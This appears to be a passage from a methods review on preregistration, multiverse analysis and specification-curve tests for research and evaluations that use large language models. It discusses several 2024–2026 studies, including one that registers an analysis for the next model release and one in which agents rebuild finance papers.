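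Evidence on ordinary preregistration is weaker. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies typically had larger samples, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro cites this comparison as a sign that preregistration is working, although it showed no benefit on these last two measures. This may be because many plans are too vague to constrain researchers. For example, a plan to "exclude outliers" allows any cut-off.

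### What a plan for an LLM experiment should contain

Vaccaro's preregistration template for experiments on AI agents is meant to make researchers commit in advance to choices that a standard psychology form would leave open. Most of it applies equally to studies that use an LLM to label texts.

| Part of the plan | What the researcher records |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version (gpt-4-0125-preview, not "GPT-4") and access date, or the identifying hash and compression of an open-weight model |
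| Settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, random seeds, token limits, timeouts and retries |
| Prompts | The full text, including system messages and solved examples |
| Retrieval | The search method, the documents, and any filtering or ranking |
| Unusable responses | Whether to drop, retry or fill in refusals and malformed answers, or count them as a separate category |
| LLM judge | Its version and prompt, and what to do if judges disagree or refuse |
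| Analysis | The main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |
| Development history | How many prompts and which models the researcher tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
| Records | Where to find the raw outputs and code, and a statement that data collection has not begun |

The development history is the least familiar part of an LLM preregistration. Testing prompts before a study is normal and often necessary, but it can undo the benefit of registering. Suppose a researcher tries 15 prompts on the same newspaper articles, finds one that gives a significant difference at the 5% level, and registers it. If there is no real difference and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one prompt gives a significant result is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54%. Running the registered prompt on the same articles at temperature 0 would reproduce nearly the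 same labels, so the "confirmatory" result would add almost no evidence.

Under the template, the researcher would disclose the 15 attempts, which at least warns readers. A better design is to develop the prompt on some articles and register the test for others. The result would then no longer depend on luck in the first sample, but any bias in the prompt would carry over to the new articles.

When researchers can't make every decision in advance, the template allows staged plans, in which they register, before seeing any results, rules for responding to early ones. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%.

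Robustness checks also need to be preregistered, with every model and prompt listed beforehand and every result reported. Suppose each model independently has a 50% chance of showing a certain pattern by luck. Three preregistered models would all show it 12.5% of the time. A researcher who tries six models has a 66% chance of finding at least three that show it, and could report only those three as a successful check.

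Vaccaro acknowledges that detailed plans take work and sometimes oblige researchers to report an analysis they later recognise as poor. Researchers can then add a better analysis and explain the change, which is less damaging than hiding that they tried several analyses.

### Preregistering an evaluation

Companies that test their own models have an obvious reason to report the most flattering benchmarks. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for planning and reporting evaluations that covers this problem among others. It has six phases:

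1. Define the purpose of the evaluation and its technical objectives.
2. Choose the methods and specify the analysis.
3. Write a project plan and register it.
4. Run pilots, then collect the full data.
5. Analyse the data.
6. Draw conclusions, explain any departures from the plan, and register the final report beside it.

The protocol separates the purpose from the objectives because evaluators often decide what to measure without saying what the result is for. A company choosing a customer service model and a regulator assessing the same model's risks may need different tests. Even in red teaming, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, Carro and colleagues want evaluators to estimate the risk from the problems they find, instead of just finding as many as possible.

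The registered plan can be public or private. An evaluator testing whether a model helps with weapons might show the plan only to a review board or another trusted party. This protects sensitive test items, but the public then has to rely on that party to check the report against the plan.

Pilots come after registration in this sequence, which is risky if the registered settings contain a bug. An evaluator who had registered SecEval's five-token limit, for example, would have committed to a configuration that gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. The protocol lets evaluators fix such problems and document the change. It also lets them adjust the analysis plan after a first look at the full data, which is harder to justify. An analysis chosen at that point again depends on the data, as in T(y; φ(y)), and registration makes the change visible without removing that dependence.

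Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, five based on existing studies and one hypothetical. The cases show how to fill in the plan, but they don't test whether registering it changes what evaluators report. Carro and colleagues consider the protocol most useful for audits and other high-stakes decisions, and poorly suited to urgent tests, purely exploratory work, and routine evaluations with well-understood methods. The exception for routine evaluations should probably be narrow, because Berriche and colleagues found that published documentation often leaves settings unspecified, even for familiar benchmarks.

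### Objections to preregistration

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), whom Vaccaro quotes, saw little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. They thought preregistration suits traditional experiments because each one is expensive. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, that if trying another version costs almost nothing, something other than cost has to limit how many versions researchers try. Systematic reviews offer a precedent. Registering them in databases such as PROSPERO has become widely accepted, even though anyone can reanalyse published studies cheaply and repeatedly.

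Vaccaro disputes the related argument that open code makes preregistration unnecessary because anyone can rerun a cheap experiment. Shared code, Vaccaro replies, reproduces the one configuration in the paper but gives no information about the others its author tried. Readers could test alternatives themselves, but reviewers rarely have time, testing many configurations gets expensive, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. Open code and preregistration therefore work best together, because readers can then see exactly what the researcher ran and when they chose it.

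Any single registered plan is also somewhat arbitrary. A different prompt or model might have given another answer, as it did in Vaccaro's simulation. Registration stops the researcher from choosing a configuration for its result, but it can't make that configuration representative of the rest. Researchers who want a broader conclusion can register a set of configurations and a rule for combining them.

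A preregistered plan can commit to an estimate, a prediction or a performance measure instead of a significance test. Researchers can also report unexpected findings as exploratory and test them in a second study. Preregistration therefore need not favour significance tests or discourage unexpected discoveries, as other critics worry it does.

The hardest objection to answer is that a researcher can secretly test many configurations and then register whichever one worked. This is easier with an LLM, where a secret trial run takes an afternoon, than in experiments on people, where it requires participants. Vaccaro's template asks for the development history and a statement that data collection has not begun, so a researcher who did this would have to lie explicitly. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could require small changes to the plan, which would make results collected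 beforehand unusable. A researcher could also register many plans privately and publish only the successful one. The registration site AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework eventually makes registrations public. These measures make cheating harder but rely partly on honesty.

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah offer a stronger safeguard in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, registers it together with a list of eligible future models, and runs the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody except a model's developer can search for a favourable prompt on it before it becomes available. The protocol also assumes that a prompt that produces a false result on one model will often fail to do so on the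 next.

The eligibility rule must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies. It might name model families and set a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score or a limit on unusable answers. The plan also needs a rule for abandoning a model. Otherwise, a researcher could reject an inconvenient result by calling the model unsuitable. Thomas and colleagues discarded any model that gave invalid answers more than half the time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed this test in every configuration.

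They tested the protocol on two tasks in which any effect would be false. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by people or by AI. The reviews predate widely available LLMs, so the correct share of AI reviews is presumably zero, and a configuration counted as a hack if it labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in half of the pairs in the full data set, and a configuration counted as a hack if it chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

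The study covered 11 configurations and 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations changed only the temperature or put ten items in one prompt. Others nudged the model, for example by describing the dietary programme as promising. For each hack, Thomas and colleagues checked whether the same configuration also produced a hack on the next model released. The protocol would have blocked 17 of 23 hacks on the peer reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%).

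### How much of the blocking is chance

The diary result looks less impressive compared with chance. Coin flips reach the 53% threshold in about 31% of samples of 100 pairs, so the next model would miss it about 69% of the time even if every hack were only luck.

Thomas and colleagues varied the threshold and concluded that the protocol works well unless the threshold is very small. But hacks that occur by chance also disappear more often as the threshold rises. The table compares two chance benchmarks with the results, which are recounted from the rates they published for each model and configuration. The coin-flip column assumes 100 valid answers. The last column assumes that a hack recurs on the next model at the overall rate of hacks across all 184 usable combinations of model and configuration.

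| Threshold for a hack | Hacks | Hacks that disappeared | Expected with coin flips | Expected if models are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 44 | 32 (73%) | 69% | 76% |
| 55% | 19 | 16 (84%) | 82% | 90% |
| 59% | 2 | 2 (100%) | 96% | 99% |

At every threshold, the observed share is close to what chance alone would give. The 59% threshold is the most informative because, according to Thomas and colleagues, it is where a result from 100 pairs becomes significant at p < .05. By chance, about 8 of the 184 combinations would reach it, but only 2 did. Most of the 44 "hacks" were therefore ordinary fluctuations of a few points that no researcher could have reported as significant.

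In the diary task, the protocol eliminated lucky results, as a fresh test should. But the task doesn't show that waiting for a new model is better than collecting new data. Testing the same model on 100 new pairs might have eliminated just as many lucky results, and Thomas and colleagues compared the two methods only for real effects.

The peer reviews are a better test, because an accurate model would label none of them as AI. Hacks occurred in 23 of 197 usable combinations, so about 88% of them would have disappeared if successive models were unrelated. Only 74% did, which suggests that some hacks carry over, though with just 23 hacks the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 88%. Four of the six that survived came from prompts containing ten reviews at once. With one of these prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 3% of the reviews as AI and the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 13%,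 so a researcher who had registered that prompt would have got a stronger false result.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of seven configurations that had produced hacks on the previous model, six did not produce them on Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks were diary hacks, and five of those disappeared. If each diary hack had a 69% probability of disappearing by chance, at least five would disappear about 40% of the time, so this result adds little evidence.

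The count of seven also depends on an unregistered choice, the use of GPT-5.4 as the previous model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 shortly before the registration, and it was not on the plan's list of pilot models. Starting from GPT-5.3 Chat instead would have given five hacks, all of them blocked. The conclusion is the same either way, but even a careful plan can fail to specify how a number will be calculated.

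Because a dishonest researcher would not register a hack at random, Thomas and colleagues simulated one who registers either the configuration with the highest rate on the current model or the one that has worked most often so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of these hacks. It blocked at least 50% when each developer's models were considered separately, though some of these groups were very small. The diary results in these tests have the same problem with chance as the main diary results.

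To check that the protocol doesn't also block real effects, they resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of the pairs. The next model detected an effect again about as often as the original model did on a new sample. The detection threshold was again 53%, so these results don't show how often a conventional significance test would find the effect.

### What the next-model protocol costs

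The wait is usually short. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next eligible model. A researcher who accepted models from only one developer would wait longer.

A more serious problem is that changing the model changes the measuring instrument. Suppose a researcher shows that one model's labels agree well with those of human readers, then has to use its successor. The evidence of agreement applies only to the old model, and the new one may handle irony or refusals differently. The plan can require the new model to pass the same check on a specified set of human labels. Without this check, a failed confirmation is hard to interpret, because the first result may have been false or the new model may be worse at the task.

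The protocol also leaves the texts unchanged. If the articles in a sample happen to differ between two newspapers, or the researcher chose a period in which they differed, an accurate new model will find the same difference. Neither test task could reveal this problem, because both used samples with almost no effect. Researchers who can get new texts should register them along with the new model.

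The protocol suits only some evaluation questions. A claim that LLMs in general share a certain bias can sensibly be tested on the next model, where it should also hold, but a claim about how safe GPT-5.5 is has to be tested on GPT-5.5. Even when a general claim fails on a new model, the reason may be that developers fixed the problem, as Queen and Zou's expired findings suggest.

Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan gives much less protection, since the researcher can search again once the model is released. Using their low threshold, Thomas and colleagues found at least one hack on four of the six models released after their registration. They also propose building the protocol into AI systems that conduct research by themselves, so that an analyst agent must commit to a procedure before the model for the final test exists.

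### Adoption and official guidance

Preregistration is routine in some fields. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of medical trials, has more than half a million entries, and the Open Science Framework more than 100,000 public registrations. In AI evaluation, it is still mostly a recommendation. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it uses preregistration, and Paskov and colleagues (2025) recommended it as a gold standard for evaluations. Neither gave much detail on how to do it.

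Official guidance on evaluation is also at an early stage. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March and described the practices as voluntary. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to the NIST draft for the particular problems of testing agents. It does not cover the interpretation of results.

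Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to ask authors whether they preregistered an experiment on AI agents and, if not, why not. Funders could make preregistration a condition of a grant, as some already require clinical trials to be registered.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel et al.) reports that the field for a preregistration link was empty for all 635 benchmarks in its database. The figure is correct, but it is weak evidence about whether evaluators preregister. The database draws on published results and automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, and its designers deliberately left commitments made before a test to separate registration systems. The field appears to be filled only when someone volunteers a link. An evaluator could have registered a plan that the database doesn't record, so the empty fields show only that readers can't yet find such plans there.

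## Multiverse analysis of LLM pipelines

A preregistered study usually commits to one specification, so readers can't tell whether another reasonable one would have given a different result. A multiverse analysis runs all the reasonable specifications and reports every result. Steegen and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2016. They reanalysed a study that linked women's fertility and relationship status to outcomes such as political attitudes, using between 120 and 210 specifications.

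The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the research question and the exact quantity to estimate (the estimand).
2. List the decisions that lead from the question to the result.
3. List the defensible options for each decision.
4. Remove combinations of options that do not work together.
5. Run every remaining specification, or a random sample if there are too many.
6. Report every result, including the runs that failed.

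*Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a multidisciplinary guide to the method, recommends preregistering the grid after the fourth step, along with the reasons for including or excluding each option.

### Reading a grid of 48 configurations

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether newspaper A publishes a larger share of articles hostile to a policy than newspaper B. The estimand is the difference between the two shares. The researcher considers four prompt wordings, three models, two source rules (remove exact duplicates only, or near-duplicates as well) and two parsing rules (accept only a bare label, or find the label anywhere in the answer). This gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations, all with the same statistical test.

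The grid requires only 12 labelling runs, one for each pair of prompt and model, because the source and parsing rules work on stored responses.

Suppose 36 of the 48 configurations show a significantly larger share for newspaper A. To see which choice affects the result, the researcher calculates, for each choice, the percentage of significant results under each option and compares the highest percentage with the lowest.

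| Choice | Significant results under each option | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 10, 9, 9 and 8 of 12 | 17 points |
| Model | 15, 14 and 7 of 16 | 50 points |
| Source rule | 19 and 17 of 24 | 8 points |
| Parsing rule | 14 (strict) and 22 (lenient) of 24 | 33 points |

The model appears to matter most, but a table of models against parsing rules gives a different picture.

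| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Model 2 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Model 3 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

Model 3 agrees with the others except under the strict rule. Perhaps it adds an explanation to each label, which would make the strict rule reject most of its answers. Without the eight configurations that pair Model 3 with the strict rule, 36 of the remaining 40 give the same result.

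An ordinary robustness check, which changes one choice at a time, could easily miss this. It covers only 7 of the other 47 configurations, whichever one it starts from. A researcher who started with model 1 and the lenient rule would never try model 3 with the strict rule.

The researcher should report the median and range of the estimates as well as the number of significant results, because with many thousands of articles even a difference of one point can be statistically significant.

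### Which options belong in the grid

The third step is the hardest. Short and colleagues consider an option defensible if a researcher could use it alone in a study and justify that choice to peer reviewers. Two options can pass this test and still measure different things. For example, psychologists commonly score some memory and attention tasks by the proportion of correct answers or by an index that corrects for a person's tendency to answer "yes". The proportion measures overall accuracy, while the index measures sensitivity.

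Short and colleagues therefore add a second, optional test from Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), which is whether the options are equivalent. Options are equivalent if the researcher can treat them as interchangeable on a stated criterion, such as measuring the same concept, testing the same effect, or estimating it with similar precision. Del Giudice and Gangestad sort options into equivalent (type E), nonequivalent (type N) and uncertain (type U). In an LLM study, it helps to separate nonequivalent options that answer a different question, which may still be worth running, from those that answer the same question badly, which are not.

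| Kind of option | Example in the newspaper study | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Two prompts with the same definition of hostility in different words | Put both in the grid |
| Measures something else | A prompt about hostility to the minister instead of the policy | Build a separate grid |
| Worse | A parsing rule that mistakes the first word of a sentence for a label | Leave it out and explain why |
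| Uncertain | Labels from headlines instead of full articles | Run it separately, or include it if the analysis is exploratory |

The researcher has to judge combinations of options as well as each option alone. For example, the line-break stop sequence on RedSage-Bench suits a model that replies with one letter but not a reasoning model.

Setting a minimum standard in advance can help identify such combinations. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes a combination of model, data set and prompt only if at least 80% of the answers are readable. On one data set, 94% to 99% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers were readable with three of the prompt variants, but only 0.2% were readable with a paraphrased prompt. The same threshold would probably remove model 3 with the strict rule from the newspaper study. If the researcher sets the threshold only after seeing the 48 results, readers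 can't tell whether the researcher removed those eight configurations because their answers were unreadable or because their results disagreed.

The size of the effect should never be the standard for choosing which options to keep. Short and colleagues point out that a biased measurement can also produce a larger or more consistent effect, so keeping the options with the strongest results would be a form of p-hacking.

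Researchers can also look for defensible options in published studies, or ask a panel of experts or many independent analysts. Options found in these ways reflect the field's habits, including its publication bias. In LLM research, the models in published studies are also often more than a year old, so relying on precedent may favour models that nobody would choose today.

### How padding distorts a multiverse

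Including weak options can make a real effect look fragile. Suppose 40% of newspaper A's articles and 30% of newspaper B's are truly hostile, and the researcher samples 1,000 from each. If a configuration labels 95% of articles correctly, with errors equally likely in both newspapers and in both directions, the expected difference shrinks from 10 points to 9, and a significance test detects it about 99% of the time. With 65% accuracy, the expected difference is 3 points, and the test detects it about 27% of the time.

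A grid of 12 accurate configurations would therefore give almost 12 significant results on average. After adding 36 inaccurate ones, the expected share of significant results is

(12 × 0.99 + 36 × 0.27) / 48 ≈ 45%

The median estimate would also fall to around 3 or 4 points. Most of the grid measures hostility badly, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the finding depends on arbitrary choices.

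Auspurg (2025) made a similar criticism of a political science multiverse with 3.6 billion specifications. After Auspurg defined a clear estimand, many of the specifications were no longer justified, and those specifications had produced much of the variation.

Adding near-identical analyses to a multiverse can also make a weak result look robust. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) imagine computing the average of a billion observations a million times, each time leaving out a different observation close to the average. The results would all agree, but the analyses would not have tested any choice that matters. Running fifty paraphrases of one prompt on the same model could have a similar effect. Linde and colleagues therefore recommend varying a mix of decisions about which data to include, how to measure the concept and which statistical method to use.

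### Politicians' language in 960 specifications

Linde and colleagues applied the method to three published studies in computational social science. In one of them, Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025) measured signs of two traits, agency and communion, in German politicians' speeches, posts and interviews. They compared several classifiers and chose the LLM DeepSeek-V3 because it had the highest F1 score. They used it to label 15,000 sentences and found that language signalling communion was more common in left-leaning parties.

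The multiverse had 960 specifications, of which 288 used one of four LLMs with one of six prompt set-ups. The other 672 used older text classifiers trained on labelled examples. Linde and colleagues also varied the training data, the sample of sentences and the statistical model. They plotted the two statistical models separately because the models estimate different quantities.

Most estimates had the same direction as the original finding, but their size depended on the classifier. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave consistently lower estimates than the rest. With a sample of 300 sentences per party (2,100 in total), most confidence intervals included zero, probably in part because the sample was so small. By the precision criterion, this sample is arguably worse than the original 15,000 sentences rather than equivalent to it.

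Many runs also had failures that published papers rarely mention. The LLM Teuken left more than half of the sentences unclassified in every configuration, while Gemma 3 always left less than 1%. Failure rates differed between parties, so the failures could bias the comparison as well as make it less precise. Linde and colleagues grouped the results by failure rate and advised readers not to trust those with the highest rates. A preset limit on failures would have excluded Teuken.

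The researchers also struggled to decide whether the classifiers were equivalent. If a higher F1 score makes a classifier better, most of the grid should be dropped, because the original study had already found many of these methods inferior to DeepSeek-V3. They kept these methods because earlier published work had used such methods and because F1 doesn't show whether errors fall more heavily on some parties than on others. The second reason is strong when scores are close. In Yang and Wang's simulated drug study, the least accurate annotator came closest to the true effect. But that reason does not justify keeping a classifier that fails on most of the text.

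Linde and colleagues left DeepSeek-V3 itself out of the grid because they considered results from models hosted by outside companies impossible to reproduce. The grid therefore tests whether other classifiers support the original conclusion, but not how much that conclusion depended on the prompt for DeepSeek-V3.

In one of the two other studies, a link between trade with China and news coverage of China was positive in every specification that ran. The other, a study of friendships in school classrooms, shows that robustness can differ even between claims in the same paper. The finding that helpful children have more ties held in all but 5 of 324 specifications, but the finding that children with similar levels of helpfulness tend to be friends was significant in only 47. These were 41 of the 162 specifications that used the absolute difference between two children's scores and 6 of the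 162 that used the squared difference.

### Rebuilding 324 finance papers

Building a multiverse for someone else's study used to take weeks. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave this task to agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Their sample was 324 papers that draw on 13 natural experiments, events such as a new state law or trading rule that affect some companies and not others.

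For each paper, the agents rebuilt the data, usually from the original databases, and tried to reproduce the main estimate. One agent then listed every choice that could affect the estimate, with a median of 26 choices and 215 options per paper. Another agent, the choice auditor, rated each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It picked the four to eight choices it considered most consequential and combined their valid and questionable options into a grid. The median grid had 192 specifications.

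Unlike analyst agents that search freely for a finding, these agents worked under rules meant to stop results from influencing choices:

- Agents that rebuilt the data could not test the effect of the event on any outcome.
- The choice auditor fixed the grid and the method for computing p-values after the main estimate had been reproduced or the attempt had failed, but before any agent estimated an alternative.
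- No agent could read a critique, replication or reanalysis of the paper.
- Separate agents checked the work at each stage.

Gao and Xiao counted a specification as supporting a paper's claim if the estimate had the published sign and p was below .10. Among claims of an effect in a particular direction, an average of 25% of specifications supported the claim, and 23% of the claims had no support from any specification. An average of 68% of specifications gave the published sign, whether or not p was below .10.

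These averages overstate how much the findings depend on analysis choices, because the agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. When they failed, the rebuilt sample usually differed in size from the original, so the grid started from different data. They reproduced 15 of the 18 estimates for which they found the original data or code.

The reproduced claims are therefore more informative. When Gao and Xiao could identify the paper's own specification in the grid, it supported the claim in 81% of cases. It fell short of 100% mainly because the grid often used a different method for computing p-values. Changing one choice lowered average support to 64%, changing two lowered it to 57%, and changing three or more to 47%. Checks that changed only one choice at a time would have made these claims look more robust than the full grid did.

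Gao and Xiao identified the most influential choice by measuring the gap between options, as in the newspaper example. In the median paper, the largest gap was 23 points. Some gap would appear by chance, so they also shuffled the option labels among otherwise identical specifications, which gave a median largest gap of 7 points.

In 50 of 306 papers, one choice decided the result, meaning that at least half of the specifications supported the claim under one option and at most 10% did under another. One of these papers studied a law that states adopted at different times. The auditor accepted three statistical methods designed for this situation. The claim was supported in 100% of specifications using one method, 81% using another and 2% using the third. Reporting only that 61% of all specifications supported the claim would hide this disagreement.

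Questionable options do not seem to explain the low support. Average support was 23% in grids restricted to options rated valid, and 24% for the same papers when questionable options were included. Restoring the original authors' choices where the auditor had excluded them raised average support only from 23% to 26%. But a single auditor rated the options for each paper, and Gao and Xiao did not test whether another auditor would have built a similar grid. The models may also have seen the papers and critiques of them in training, and a ban on reading critiques can't undo that exposure.

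### Disputes over what a multiverse can show

Gelman, who helped introduce the method in 2016, has since warned against taking it too seriously. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman distinguish three uses: criticising a study, persuading readers that a result is robust, and drawing a conclusion when the right analysis is uncertain. They consider the method best suited to criticism. A critic can show that a researcher could have reported something else using only analyses the researcher might plausibly have run, even if those analyses answer slightly different questions.

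Persuading readers with a multiverse analysis is harder because they must accept its grid of specifications. Orben and Przybylski (2019) ran many specifications on data about teenagers' technology use and well-being, and concluded that any association was small. Twenge and colleagues (2022) analyzed the same data with a different grid, focused on girls and social media, and found a substantial negative association.

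Rohrer and colleagues see incoherent estimands as a central problem for drawing conclusions from a multiverse analysis. If half of the analyses in a grid estimate hostility to a policy and the other half estimate hostility to a minister, the spread of results reflects both uncertainty about each quantity and the difference between them. Many-analyst projects have the same problem. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the football red-card study and found that results varied much less when they kept only analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

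Readers may also mistake the share of specifications that agree for the probability that a finding is true. In the newspaper example, 36 of 48 configurations showed a difference, but this does not make the difference 75% likely to be real. Adding 20 paraphrases of the most favourable prompt would raise the share without adding any evidence. Each result from a justified specification is a possible answer, regardless of how many specifications produce it.

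Another objection comes from Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), who tested in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse* whether a choice has the same influence in new samples. They used ten psychology replication projects, in which many laboratories had followed the same protocol. Counting each outcome in each laboratory as a study gave them 294 studies from 211 samples. They varied the rules for excluding participants and computing scores, which usually produced thousands of results per study.

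The most influential choice differed between laboratories. In a project on whether a demanding task weakens later self-control, the rule for outliers mattered most in one laboratory, and the minimum accuracy required of participants mattered most in another. A multiverse analysis of a single sample may therefore identify a choice that matters only in that sample. Chance probably explains part of the difference, because the samples typically had fewer than 100 people, and excluding a few can noticeably change the result.

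The effects of choices in LLM pipelines might repeat more reliably across samples. If a model misclassifies irony as hostility in one sample of newspaper articles, it will probably do so in another sample from the same newspapers. A researcher can easily check this by running the grid separately on two halves of the articles and comparing the results.

In 70% of the same studies, however, no specification gave a significant effect in the predicted direction, and in 46% none gave a significant effect in either direction. By contrast, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false positive for 94% of hypotheses with no true effect by changing the LLM configuration. The projects differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a likely reason for the gap is that a new exclusion rule leaves most of the data unchanged, whereas a new model can change any label.

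Short and colleagues address several of these objections. They recommend matching the grid to its purpose. A broad set of defensible options suits a study of why published findings disagree, while a test of one effect may need the narrower set of equivalent options. Analyses that adjust for different variables may estimate different effects, so they may need separate grids. Short and colleagues also warn against interpreting frequency as probability.

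This deals with incoherent estimands only if researchers judge equivalence honestly. Rohrer and colleagues worry that, without preregistration, researchers could call options equivalent when those options support the desired result. Short and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria and thresholds for equivalence add degrees of freedom. They also acknowledge that some researchers reject the idea of equivalence because any change in processing changes the data. Linde and colleagues suggest registered reports, in which independent experts can remove options from the grid before anyone runs it. The experts may also disagree, but they won't know which options favour the hypothesis.

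Short and colleagues also recommend measuring how similar the data sets from different specifications are. If two prompts give the same label to 99% of the articles, their agreement on the final result counts as little more than one piece of evidence. A significance test that treats the 48 results as independent would therefore exaggerate the evidence.

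## Specification curves and their joint tests

Readers of a multiverse analysis often want a single conclusion from all the specifications. Counting the significant results does not provide one, because the specifications overlap and their results are not independent. *Specification curve analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020) proposed a graph of all the results and a joint significance test that accounts for this dependence.

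The graph's upper panel shows the estimates from all specifications, ordered from lowest to highest. The lower panel has a row for each option, with marks showing which specifications used it. Readers can see how closely the estimates agree and which options go with high or low estimates.

In an invented example, a researcher has 200 articles from each of two newspapers, A and B. The researcher labels each article as hostile or not, using three models (X, Y and Z) and two prompt wordings, each with and without solved examples, which gives 12 specifications. Each estimate is the share of hostile articles in newspaper A minus the share in newspaper B, in percentage points. About 35% of all articles count as hostile.

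| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference** | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| Model | Z | Z | Z | Z | Y | X | Y | X | Y | X | Y | X |
| Wording | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Examples | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

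All the differences are positive, with a median of 7.0 points. The four highest are significant at the 5% level, and the highest has p = .012. Model Z produced the four lowest.

### The test step by step

The null hypothesis of the joint test is that the newspapers do not differ under any of the 12 specifications. The researcher tests it as follows:

1. Summarise the observed curve in one number, such as the median difference or the number of significant results in the same direction.
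2. Shuffle the newspaper names among the 400 articles. Each article keeps its text and its 12 labels, so any remaining link between newspaper and label is due to chance.
3. Recompute all 12 differences and their p-values with the shuffled names.
4. Record the same summary number for the new curve.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 500 shuffled curves.
6. Calculate the share of shuffled curves that are at least as extreme as the observed one. This share is the p-value.

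Suppose the median is at least 7.0 points from zero in 44 of the 500 shuffles, which gives a p-value of 44/500 = .088. Suppose also that 26 shuffles give four or more significant results in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 26/500 = .052. By either measure, the curve as a whole is not significant at the 5% level, even though a researcher could have published any of its four significant results.

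The shuffles cost almost nothing, because the researcher reuses the stored labels and sends no new requests to a model.

The joint test can also work when the individual tests are faulty. In a simulation with no true effect, Simonsohn and colleagues used a type of regression that did not suit the data. Each of five specifications gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, but the joint test gave one only about 5% of the time, because the same fault affected both the observed and the resampled curves.

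### Why specifications are not independent votes

If the 12 tests were independent and the newspapers did not differ, four or more would be significant about 0.2% of the time. This happened in about 5% of the shuffles. All 12 specifications use the same 400 articles, so an unusual sample affects most of them at once.

Real data show the same pattern. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, an earlier version of their paper, re-examined a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Of 1,728 specifications, 1,704 gave an estimate in the predicted direction, and 37 of these were significant. When they shuffled the names among the hurricanes, 425 of 500 data sets gave at least 37 significant results (p = .85). The near-unanimous direction of the estimates was not statistically significant either (p = .156).

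They also reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had applied for jobs with fictitious résumés under randomly assigned names. Résumés with distinctively Black names received fewer calls from employers in all 90 specifications, and the difference was significant in 85. The joint test on the number of significant results gave p < .002, but the test on the number of estimates in the same direction gave p = .125. Their method counts a shuffled data set that ties with the observed result as half, so all 90 estimates must have agreed in direction in about a quarter of the shuffled data sets.

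The choice of summary statistic is another researcher degree of freedom. A second claim from the résumé experiment was that applicants with Black names gained less from a better résumé. Testing this claim gave p = .030 using the median effect, p = .13 using the share of estimates in the predicted direction, and p = .162 using the share of significant estimates. Researchers should therefore choose the statistic before seeing the curve.

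New data add more evidence than new specifications do, because specifications run on the same data share its peculiarities. In *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis*, Strzelczyk, Vetsch and Langer (2026) ran 576 specifications on brain recordings from two separate groups of children and young people. In both groups, the apparent link between the disorder and a brain-wave measure depended on age and on how the researchers processed the signal. The second group could have contradicted the first, so its agreement is further evidence for this result.

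### What to shuffle when a model produced the data

With LLM data, the right unit to shuffle depends on what the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about.

| Conclusion about | What to shuffle | What must stay together |
|---|---|---|
| Two newspapers, from LLM labels | Newspaper names among articles | All labels for an article |
| One model's response to one question | Experimental conditions among responses | All scores for a response |
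| One model's responses to questions in general | Conditions within each question, for the whole question at once | All responses to a question |
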